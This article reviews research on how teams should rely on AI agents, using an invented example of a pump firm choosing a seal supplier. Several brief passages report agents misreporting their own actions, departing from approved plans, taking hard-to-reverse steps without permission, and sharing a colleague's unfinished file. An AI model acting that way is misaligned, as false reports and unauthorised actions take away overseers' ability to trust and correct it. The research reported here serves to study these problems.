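# Keeping human reliance on AI agents appropriate in teams that people lead

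## What appropriate reliance on an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, without anyone telling it each step. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question about suppliers, while an agent can find the suppliers, write to them, wait for replies and put the prices in a table. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. The share of interactions in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

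In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw on research on human teams to define a team as two or more members who share goals, have roles and depend on one another. They count AI agents as possible members, but caution that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for a decision or an action. A human-led team is a team with at least one AI agent in which people set the goals, make the final decisions and answer for the result, including any of the agent's work they never looked at.

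In an invented example, a buyer, an engineer and an accountant at a firm that makes garden pumps have to choose a new supplier of rubber seals, and they have one agent to help them. The agent gathers quotes, compares them and drafts a recommendation. The buyer makes the final choice and answers to the director for it. The engineer knows what the seals must withstand, and the accountant knows what the firm can pay. None of them has time to read every quote in full, which is why they use an agent.

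### Trust and reliance

Reliance is how far a person's actions and decisions depend on what the agent does or says. It is a behaviour that an observer can in principle see. This distinguishes it from trust, which Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* defines as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Their "agent" can be a machine or another person.

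Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. What people have seen and heard of a machine forms their beliefs about it. Those beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can keep people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. The engineer in the pump firm may think highly of the agent and still compare the seals by hand, because explaining the test standards to it would take all morning.

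People also rely on systems they do not trust. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which participants did so out of obedience to authority, or because they had found their own way to use an imperfect system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds more ordinary motives, such as saving time and reducing workload. If the quotes expire on Friday and the director wants the agent used, the accountant will probably work from its table even without trusting its figures.

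A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people will behave. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. This is one laboratory result, from a condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, and Lee and See call it unexpected. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which assertive wording made people rely more on an AI system without trusting it more, though another study they reviewed found that assertive wording had no direct effect on reliance.

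Trust still matters because it guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. It guides reliance better when it is specific. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that reflects the capabilities of particular functions rather than the system as a whole. For example, the pump firm may have good reason to trust the agent's arithmetic but not its reading of delivery terms.

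### Relying too much and too little

In research on automation, misuse has long meant relying on a machine where one should not, and disuse has meant rejecting what it can do. Lee and See give examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse and disuse are now called over-reliance and under-reliance. With an agent, over-reliance means accepting work that someone should have corrected, and under-reliance means refusing or redoing work that was good.

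Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as over-reliance when people delegate a decision they should have kept. They stress that over-reliance is usually unintentional. Their examples include lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations generated by a language model, not knowing that the cited cases did not exist.

Over-reliance in the pump firm could look like this (the figures are illustrative). The agent lists supplier A at €41,000 a year and supplier B at €44,000, and recommends A. But A's price leaves out delivery, which costs another €6,000, while B's includes it. The delivery terms are on the second page of A's quote, in a folder that all three people can open, but none of them does. The buyer signs with A, and the firm pays €3,000 a year more than it would have paid B.

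Now suppose the agent had included delivery and correctly ranked B first. The accountant remembers an arithmetic slip from the week before, discards the table and spends two days rebuilding it from the quotes. The new table matches the old one in every line, but B's offer has lapsed in the meantime. This is under-reliance, which is harder to spot than over-reliance because it looks like diligence.

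Appropriate reliance means using the agent's work where it is good enough, and checking, changing or refusing it where it is not. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it. They quote a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They do not consider it appropriate to accept everything from a very accurate system, even though the results will be good, because the person is merely complying.

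All of these definitions are awkward because they judge reliance by the quality of the work, which the person usually does not know when deciding whether to rely on it. A short check that finds nothing wrong should not count as under-reliance. Spending ten minutes checking the quote at the top of the ranking would have been sensible in both versions of the supplier story. It would have exposed the missing delivery charge in one version and given the accountant a reason to keep the table in the other.

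Under-reliance on AI can be as large a problem as over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied human teams in a question-answering game where each team could consult two AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These percentages have different bases, so they are not directly comparable. The averages also hide variation, since teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on a wrong one. Skill at the questions did not predict skill at using the AI, as some strong teams relied on it too little and some weak teams too much.

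### From advice to delegated work

Quiz teams and the participants in most experiments on reliance start with an answer of their own. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step protocol, where typically a person answers, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Both the participant and the researcher can then compare the advice with the person's first answer. But the buyer in the pump firm has not read the quotes, so the buyer has no ranking to compare with the agent's.

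Keeping the final say does not fully protect people from an AI's influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they approve the final text. Users seem to distinguish between agents that advise and agents that act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent trusted it most with analysis and recommendations, and least with tasks in which it took external actions.

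Mittal and colleagues describe how a user who hands a task to an agent also leaves it to interpret the request, make a plan, choose its actions as it goes, and decide how to report them. A person can rely on the agent at each of these points without noticing.

People who delegate a task to an agent rely first on its plan. If the buyer asks for "the best supplier" and the agent plans a search for the lowest unit price, every later step will follow that interpretation, however carefully the agent performs it. People also rely on the agent's actions, and unlike bad advice, which they can ignore, a sent email cannot be taken back. If the agent tells a supplier that the firm expects to order 20,000 seals (an illustrative number), the firm has relied on the agent before anyone has judged its work.

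Most of what the team knows about the agent's plan and actions comes from the agent's own report, which can be wrong. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, and used a language model to pick out 6,623 descriptions of agents departing from what their users expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported otherwise. In another 11.5%, the agent did not follow the expected course, for instance by departing from a plan the user had approved. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about what annoys them, and many of the posts came from programmers.

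The same researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios of such failures. Participants generally expected the kinds of failure they judged more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across 23 categories). The survey collected opinions and did not test whether anyone would notice the failures. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a report of no problems as proof that the work has none.

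Finally, people rely on an agent's silence. Some research on automation uses the word "reliance" for this alone. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it as the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm or prompt as a true sign of the state of the world. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the same behaviour as passive, in that the operator gets no alert and does not step in. Silence from a smoke detector has a fairly definite meaning, but silence from an agent can mean either that the instructions were clear or that they were unclear and the agent guessed. In the pump firm, the agent never asked whether prices should include delivery, and all three people took this to mean that there was nothing to ask. In 4.2% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, agents took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without seeking permission.

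Agreeing on everything at the start would help only up to a point. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's course of action takes shape during the work, so nobody can approve all of it beforehand. The agent may also change between tasks, as its developer updates the model or gives it new tools, so a team's earlier experience with it may be a poor guide. The paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, but it raises a real difficulty for definitions that depend on "correct" advice. Many tasks, such as choosing a supplier of rubber seals, have no answer key. People judge the result by whether it suits their purpose, and reasonable people can disagree, so "good enough" has to mean good enough for what this team needs.

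### Why people misjudge an agent

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* gives a broad account of why people misjudge when to rely on an agent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 133 human–computer interaction studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. They start from mental models, which are people's ideas of how a teammate or a machine will behave, and attribute the gap between these models and reality to false reasoning, mismatched commitments and inappropriate beliefs.

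False reasoning means drawing the wrong conclusion from the information available, perhaps because an explanation was poor or the person was overloaded. For example, the accountant sees a tidy table and wrongly infers that the agent compared like with like. Inappropriate beliefs are about ability, either the agent's or one's own. Wang and colleagues cite research in which both too much and too little self-confidence affected how people relied on AI.

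A commitment here is what a team member has undertaken to do, decide, check or answer for, as the others understand it. Commitments are mismatched when members, human or AI, have different ideas of who has undertaken what. The buyer may think the accountant checks the costs, while the accountant thinks the agent does. Wang and colleagues link blurred responsibilities to free-riding, in which people put in less effort because they expect another member to do the work. Adding people does not automatically help. In one study they discuss, groups relied on an AI system more than individuals did, partly because some members took it on themselves to remind the others of its suggestions.

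Wang and colleagues took these three causes from a 2016 paper by Rania Hodhod and Brian Magerko on agents in interactive stories, and used them to sort the literature. They did not test whether the list is complete or measure how much each cause contributes. The causes also overlap. For example, the missing delivery charge at the pump firm fits false reasoning and mismatched commitments about equally well.

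The review observes that "humans still lead teams" and that managing reliance therefore remains a challenge. Wang and colleagues want future agents to help clarify what people have committed to and to encourage active participation. For example, an agent might note in its draft recommendation that nobody has confirmed the delivery terms, and ask which team member will do it.

This proposal is untested. Wang and colleagues did not build such an agent or compare teams with and without one, and they describe the existing research as mostly short-term. Their review also cites a study of writing tools in which more intrusive systems got people to interact more but raised their expectations of valuable advice, at the risk of disappointment. An agent that reminds people of their duties could similarly lead them to assume that it will always notice when something is missing.

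## Finding where a team's reliance goes wrong

The missing delivery charge at the pump firm has several possible explanations. Perhaps each of the three people assumed that one of the others would open supplier A's quote. The buyer may have known it was their job but skipped it because they had a full week. Or the accountant may have opened the quote but overlooked the second page. A new rule that the accountant checks every quote might help in the first case. In the other two, it would add a duty without fixing the cause.

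A team can start by looking at what people did. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (October 2026) proposes examining how much control users hand over, how they oversee the work afterwards, and how they take control back. Records of these actions showed how people spread their oversight across repeated use, which trust ratings captured only in part. At the pump firm, the agent received the whole comparison, and nobody opened the folder of quotes or took back any of the work.

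Such a record shows that nobody checked, but not why. To find out, someone can ask the three people separately who they thought would check the delivery terms, what the check would have involved, and whether they expected it to find anything. It is best to do this before they discuss it and settle on a common version. The team should also review good work that somebody discarded. If it investigates only the errors that were missed, it will learn only about over-reliance and respond only by adding checks.

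### Expecting someone else to check

If the three people name three different checkers, or all name the agent, their commitments are mismatched. Free-riding can occur even when everyone knows whose job the check is. Psychologists call the tendency to work less hard in a group "social loafing", and the weaker sense of duty people feel when others could also act "diffusion of responsibility".

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested for social loafing, where people put less effort into shared work, when the partner is a robot. Participants searched circuit boards for defects, alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards,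 took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that people in the robot group looked at the boards less attentively.

The laboratory experiment was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But it is a reason to distrust the most convenient signs of effort, such as minutes spent or pages opened. A better sign of misplaced reliance is a check that someone always performs but that never finds errors, even though errors keep turning up later.

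A second or third reviewer may not solve this, because groups can rely on AI even more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether its recommendations were right or wrong, though the groups were more confident when they overruled a wrong one. The later quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* was more encouraging, since the AI seldom misled its teams. In both experiments, the members worked on the same question together. The people in the pump firm divide the work, so each can more easily assume that another has checked.

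### When the agent seems to own the work

Some firms give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether this changes how carefully people review the agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

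About a week later, the researchers invited the same managers to an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated author. Managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to them, or from a human employee called Alex. The experiment was completed by 857 managers, 44 of whom the researchers excluded for failing an attention check. They analysed the other 813, of whom 713 had submitted reviews that could be scored for accuracy.

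Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The widely quoted results come from managers whose organisations already had AI agents on an org chart.

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of errors that a manager flagged, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked a real error. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a manager needs both to be high to score well. In organisations with agents on their organisation chart, managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's work scored 0.44 on average. The AI employee label lowered this by 0.07, or 16%. In other organisations, the label raised the score by an estimated 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. The human label produced no comparable drop in either kind of organisation.

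Managers could also ask for another reviewer. Nearly all of them did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers gave managers who asked three extra reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and took away three if they had caught more. In organisations that listed agents on their organisation chart, half of the managers in the AI tool condition still asked. The AI employee label raised that share by 22 percentage points. With that label, managers also assigned themselves about 9 fewer of the 100 points of accountability, and assigned the AI system about 8 more.

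In *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the extra requests as "passing the buck". However, the draft by Wiles and colleagues also recorded whether managers asked for help after a poor review or declined it after a good one. Where agents were on the chart, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly in this sense. Managers who had reviewed badly were often right to want a second reader, but somebody has to do that second reading, and a team of three may have nobody available.

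#### The 18% figure

Business reporting often gives a larger number. The Boston Consulting Group, where three of the researchers work, summarised *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026). According to the summary, managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was labelled an employee. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeats both the 18% and the 44% as if they applied to managers in general. *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (State of Brand, 2026), a marketing blog post, ties the same 18% to organisations that include agents on their organisation charts.

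The two percentages probably describe the same drop measured in two ways. The 16% is the fall in F1, and the 18% is probably the fall in recall, which is closer to what most people mean by catching errors. Recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%, and rounding or a later analysis could account for the one-point difference. A July version of the paper still gives about 16%, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Leaving out the condition matters much more than the small difference between 16% and 18%, because most managers in the experiment worked in organisations where the label had almost no effect.

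#### What a subgroup result can bear

The comparison among managers with agents on the chart is still randomised, because they had described their organisations before the researchers assigned the labels. But if 23% of the 813 belonged to this group, it had only around 190 members, or about 60 for each label. The difference between the two kinds of organisation is significant at the 5% level for accuracy and the 1% level for review requests, but only at the 10% level for accountability.

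When a treatment has no effect on average, researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one where it seems to work. Wiles and colleagues did have a theoretical reason for their split, since they expected the label to matter only where managers found it credible. They also split the sample by AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits reproduced the pattern. This makes a chance result less likely, but repeating the experiment in organisations with agents on the org chart would give stronger evidence.

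The experiment also did not randomise which organisations had agents on their charts. Those that did tend to be larger and to encourage AI use more, so the results don't show what would happen if a firm changed its chart. The descriptions of the author also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently" started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and people may reasonably check a familiar source less. However, the human Alex had also been there for six months, without a similar drop in accuracy, which is evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

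The result is good enough to justify looking for the fault in a firm that treats its agent as a member of staff. One sign is how people talk about mistakes. A manager interviewed for the research described an agent named Kevin, and Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that when colleagues there discuss errors, they ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Another sign is that reviewers pass more and more work on to someone else while making few corrections themselves.

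### Accepting blame and doing the check

Other research seems to suggest the opposite. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine a bank team that processes loan applications, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants then read that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but they weren't told which member had caused it. They divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

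In all four studies, participants placed more responsibility on the person when the partner was an AI system than when the partner was human. In the first, 302 people imagined themselves in the team and gave themselves an average of 47.8 points with an AI partner, still slightly less than half, and 40.8 with a human colleague. In another study, with 296 people, the figures were 58.9 and 48.5. The difference also appeared when participants judged somebody else.

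Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People saw the AI system as acting within limits that others had set, so the human partner seemed to be the one who could have acted differently. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and every participant responded to a written scenario about a bank.

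The results of Nyilasy and colleagues conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues partly because the two studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, whereas the main results of Wiles and colleagues compare an AI employee with an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues also compared the AI employee with a human employee. In organisations without agents on the org chart, managers took 3.8 points more accountability on themselves with the AI employee than with the human one. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict. In organisations with agents on the org chart, managers took about 6 points less accountability with the AI employee than with the human one.

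How autonomous the AI seems could explain the reversal. If people hold the human responsible because the AI seems to be following instructions, a firm weakens that reason when it gives its agent a job title, targets and a place on the organization chart. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could vary how independent the agent appears and measure both the blame people accept and the errors they catch.

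The designs also differ in what participants had to do. Those who imagined the loan team had nothing to review and knew about the mistake before they answered, whereas the managers reviewed real documents before any harm had come to light. People who never made a check can still sincerely accept blame after the event. When the delivery bill arrives, the buyer may tell the director "this was my decision" and mean it, even if they didn't open the quote in the week when it mattered. So "Who is responsible for the supplier choice?" is a poor diagnostic question, and it is better to ask "Who was going to open supplier A's quote, and when?"

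### When checking does not pay

People may know who should check the AI's work and still not do it, because checking takes their own effort while most of the loss from not checking falls on the organisation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Let *U* be the average gain to the organisation when a worker hands a task to the AI without checking the result, rather than doing the task themselves, and let *c* be the value the worker places on the effort saved. The worker, who counts both, delegates whenever *U* is at least −*c*. When *U* is between −*c* and zero, the worker therefore delegates even though the organisation loses.

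Suppose that if the buyer leaves the comparison entirely to the agent, its mistakes will cost the pump firm €200 on average, and that an afternoon free of quotes is worth €300 to the buyer (both figures are illustrative). The buyer will hand over the work, even though they care about the firm's money and know how capable the agent is.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* also models how much workers choose to verify when their institution judges them by their results. In the model, very small differences in how well workers can verify AI output lead to sharply different behaviour. Those who verify reliably do better work with AI, while others delegate too much and check less, even though they act rationally. Two colleagues with similar skills could therefore end up with opposite problems.

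A better agent can make this harder to fix. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it becomes harder and more expensive. Modern tools fail rarely but unpredictably. If one quote in a hundred contains an error (an illustrative rate), a reviewer reads 99 sound quotes for every faulty one. Approving so much good work can also dull the reviewer's attention, an effect called approval fatigue.

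This is all theory and doesn't show how common the problem is in real offices. It does suggest a simple way to test for the cause, by asking the person to describe the check they should have made. A buyer who immediately mentions the delivery terms on the second page understood the task, so lack of time or reward is the more likely cause, and a better explanation from the agent would help little.

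### When people misjudge what the agent is good at

Handing over more work and editing less of it is not in itself a fault. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran an experiment in which 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each participant with another person or with an AI agent for 40 minutes, without saying which. The agent could chat, rewrite text, generate images and do everything else a human partner could, except submit a finished advertisement. It ran on GPT-4o, and the sessions took place in October 2024, so it was much less capable than current agents.

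Participants working with an agent sent 56% more messages than those with a human partner and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. The agent did 58% of the text work, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner. A larger share of the messages was about the task, such as instructions, suggestions and plans, and a smaller share was social or emotional. These participants wrote less but were directing the work, so a drop in editing is weak evidence of free-riding unless instructions and checks also decrease.

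Participants paired with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than those paired with another person. Independent raters scored their text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of about 2,000 advertisements on X, where users saw them roughly 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and reading time. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it did not measure how much the agent added to one person's output.

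Participants who delegated more to the agent produced better text, but not better images. They chose how much to delegate, so this is a correlation. It fits what researchers call the "jagged frontier", meaning that an AI system may do one task well and a similar-looking one badly. When people misjudge this frontier, their mistakes follow a pattern. An overall error rate would not show the pattern, but sorting past corrections and missed errors by type of work might. The pump firm might find, for example, that people keep rechecking sums that are always right and never check delivery terms, which are often wrong.

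### Refusing good work

The managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues also corrected things that were not wrong. When they believed an AI tool had written the drafts, about 30% of their flags, on average, marked something that was not an error. The researchers could count these false alarms because they knew where the errors were. A team can find them by taking a sample of work that people rejected or rewrote and asking someone else whether the new version is better.

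A common cause of too little reliance is an early mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely than other participants to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The accountant who rebuilt a correct table because of last week's arithmetic slip reacted similarly. Such aversion is not universal, and Ju and Aral point to research in which people preferred an algorithm's recommendations to a human's.

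If this is the cause, the team's use of the agent would drop after one memorable error and stay low through a long run of good work. The drop can be sensible at first, because the error may be a sign of a fault that affects every table.

Other people refuse good work because they don't want a machine to decide for them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to change it much. In the pump firm, the engineer might reject the agent's finished ranking of seals but happily use the same test data to make their own, which would suggest that they object to being told the answer.

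Workers can also have good reasons for not delegating a task to AI. O'Donnell describes a Stanford project that asked 1,500 workers in 104 jobs which tasks they would like AI to take on. Workers often didn't want AI to do the tasks that technical experts thought most suitable for it, such as checking customers' credit ratings for sales representatives. Some may have wanted to protect their role, and others may have known of difficulties the experts missed. It would be a mistake to count them all as under-relying before anyone has compared the agent's work with theirs.

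Finally, people may leave an agent unused because they cannot see what it would do for them. Summarising earlier research, Nyilasy and colleagues write that people become meaningfully less averse to AI only when they can clearly see that the system suits the task and is useful. But according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, workers who use AI only for tasks where they consider it safe may never discover what else it does well.

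Ju and Aral saw signs of people learning what an agent could do during a single session. In the minutes around a participant's praise for the agent's work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise for a human partner had no significant effect of this kind. Participants may have handed over more because they had discovered what the agent could do, though a run of good text could also have prompted both the praise and the delegation. When someone avoids the agent, a team can check whether unfamiliarity is the cause by asking that person for an example of its work on the task in question. If they have never seen any, they have no evidence for or against using it.

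Several of these causes can be present at once. The signs are clues, so a team should test them before it changes how everyone works.

| Cause | Sign | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched commitments | Asked separately, people name different checkers, or the agent | Give each check to a named person |
| Free-riding | Regular checks find nothing, yet errors surface later | Have people contribute something of their own |
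| The agent seems to own the work | People blame the agent by name and pass its work on for review | Name a person who answers for the agent's work |
| Checking does not pay | People can describe the right check but skip it | Make the check cheaper, or reward it |
| Misjudged ability | Missed errors and needless corrections cluster by type of task | Show the agent's record for each type of task |
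| An early mistake | Use falls after one error and stays low despite good work | Compare recent work with a trusted result |
| Dislike of being directed | People reject a finished answer but use the same material | Let people set criteria and adjust the result |
| Unclear value | People who avoid the agent have never seen it do the task | Run a small trial on real work |

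## Making clear who does what and who answers for it

Naming a person for each check is the easiest way to fix mismatched commitments. At the pump firm, one sentence is enough to say that the accountant will open the quotes and see what each price includes. But this helps little if the accountant never agreed to do it, or gives up halfway and tells nobody. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out in some detail what people owe each other when they take on a task together, and much of their work applies to a team with an agent.

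### What a commitment is

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman asks what distinguishes doing something together from doing it side by side. Two people who paint a house together each intend that the two of them paint it, using plans that fit together. If one means to paint it all red, the other means to paint it all blue and neither will compromise, they are not cooperating, even though both want the house painted. Partners also have to know this about each other, respond to what the other does, and be willing to help if the other has difficulty. They can have different reasons for taking part. For example, an engineer and an accountant can choose a seal together even if the engineer cares about leaks and the accountant about cash, as long as they can agree on which one to use.

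Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Teamwork* (1991), look at what happens when one partner wants to stop. One of their examples is a convoy of two cars in which only the driver in front knows the way. A driver who merely happens to be ahead can turn off without a signal, but the leader of a convoy cannot, because the driver behind is counting on one. Cohen and Levesque build this into a definition. A group is jointly committed to a goal *p*, for a reason *q*, when three conditions hold:

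- Everyone believes that the group has not yet achieved *p*.
- Everyone wants the group to achieve it.
- Until the whole group believes that it has achieved *p*, that *p* is impossible or that *q* no longer applies, each member either pursues *p* or, having privately concluded one of these things, tries to make sure that everyone else knows.

The beliefs must also be mutual, meaning that each member holds them, believes that the others hold them, and so on without end. An office can't fully achieve this, so a message that everyone has acknowledged has to suffice.

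The last condition matters most. If the engineer were working alone and discovered that supplier B's seals go brittle in cold water, she could rule out B and move on. In a team, she can stop testing B's seals but still has to tell the accountant, who may still be working on B's payment terms.

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended this kind of account to work that a group divides up. Their plans can be incomplete at the start, as real plans usually are. Members don't need to know how a colleague will do each part, but in a finished plan someone must intend to do it, and the others must believe that this person can. Grosz and Kraus also distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* it succeeds. An engineer who intends that the cost comparison comes out right will mention an odd delivery clause they notice, even though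 costs are the accountant's job.

For a working team, these accounts amount to a shared goal, a known owner for each part, and a duty for owners to tell the others when they drop a commitment or find they cannot keep it. Ordinary task lists often leave out this duty because they let owners mark a task as done but not as stopped.

### What an agent can hold

An agent can own an action, such as collecting quotes, because it can have a commitment in a limited sense. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, uses "understands" for agents in this limited way, to refer to the records an agent keeps and the actions it produces. In the same sense, an agent has a commitment if it keeps a record of the task, carries on with it and reports when it stops or cannot finish.

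People need to be able to see that record. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent was present in the teams' chats and documents and could act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. One had told the agent to respond less often. It answered "Sure", but the user had no idea where in its memory the change had gone, if anywhere. People can expect a colleague who says "sure" to make some effort to remember, but it is safer to write down what an agent has agreed to do in a place that both the team and the agent can read.

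Qadri and colleagues point out that the usual ways of holding coworkers to account for results assume that they care about their reputation and can feel shame, and the researchers see neither in an agent. The pump firm's director can ask the buyer to justify the choice of supplier and can give the next choice to someone else. If an agent chose badly, a developer can alter it, but this repairs the agent rather than holding it to account. Wang and colleagues add that letting AI act independently in fields such as healthcare and aviation raises legal and ethical problems, so people must keep the final decision.

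When an agent does nearly all the work, naming a person to answer for it may only provide somebody to blame, especially if that person has neither the time to check the work nor the power to reject it. Whoever answers for a decision should therefore be able to stop the agent, see its sources and refuse its recommendation. Giving the agent a job title does not solve the problem, and may make people feel less accountable.

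### Before the work starts

The team first lists the decisions, actions and checks between the request and the result. A decision is a choice between reasonable alternatives. An action, such as sending an email, changes something, and a check compares work with its source or a standard. People often forget to list checks because a check that finds no problems leaves no trace.

The team then assigns each decision and each check to one named person, because if two people are named, each can wait for the other to act. The team should also say who may change the agent's instructions, since a shared agent can receive conflicting ones. One user in the Google study compared their team's agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

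Next, the team states what the agent may do alone, based mainly on how easily someone could undo the action and how well the agent has done this kind of task before. In a workshop with fifteen specialists, reported in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), participants wanted to keep agents from making payments or modifying files on their own. An agent with access to a file also does not necessarily have permission to share it. In one of the Google teams, the agent posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster because it was in the team's folder. The pump firm's agent can read supplier A's price, but it should not mention it to supplier B.

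Finally, the team lists what the agent must hand back, which means the situations in which it stops and returns the matter to a named person. "Anything unusual" is too vague to be useful here. "Any quote that does not say who pays for delivery" is something an agent can act on. (How often it should interrupt people with questions is a separate problem.)

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a similar practice in one of the company's engineering teams, which keeps a roster of its people and agents and their roles. The team reports that this makes it easier to see who is responsible for a task. The article presents the company's own experience alongside a product it sells, and it does not compare teams with and without rosters.

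For the supplier choice, the list could look like this (the spending limit is illustrative).

| Decision, action or check | Person named | What the agent may do alone | What it hands back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what "best" means: price, quality, delivery time | Buyer | Suggest criteria | Any conflict between criteria |
| Ask suppliers for quotes | Buyer | Send the agreed enquiry to the listed suppliers | Questions about order size, or requests for a promise |
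| Put the quotes in one table | Accountant | Copy figures, add them up and link each to its page | Missing or unclear figures |
| Check that the seals withstand heat and pressure | Engineer | Collect data sheets | Missing tests, or tests to another standard |
| Check that all prices cover the same things | Nobody yet | List what each quote includes | Any quote that is silent on delivery |
| Check that the firm can pay | Accountant | Work out the yearly cost | Any total above €45,000 |
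| Choose the supplier | Buyer | Draft a recommendation | The choice itself |
| Sign the contract | Buyer | Nothing | Everything |

The gap is in the fifth row. None of the three people has a task that requires opening supplier A's quote at the page with the delivery terms. The engineer reads data sheets, and the buyer reads the recommendation. The accountant does check costs, but starts from the yearly total in the agent's table and checks only whether the firm can afford it. Before writing the list, all three would have said that somebody was checking the costs.

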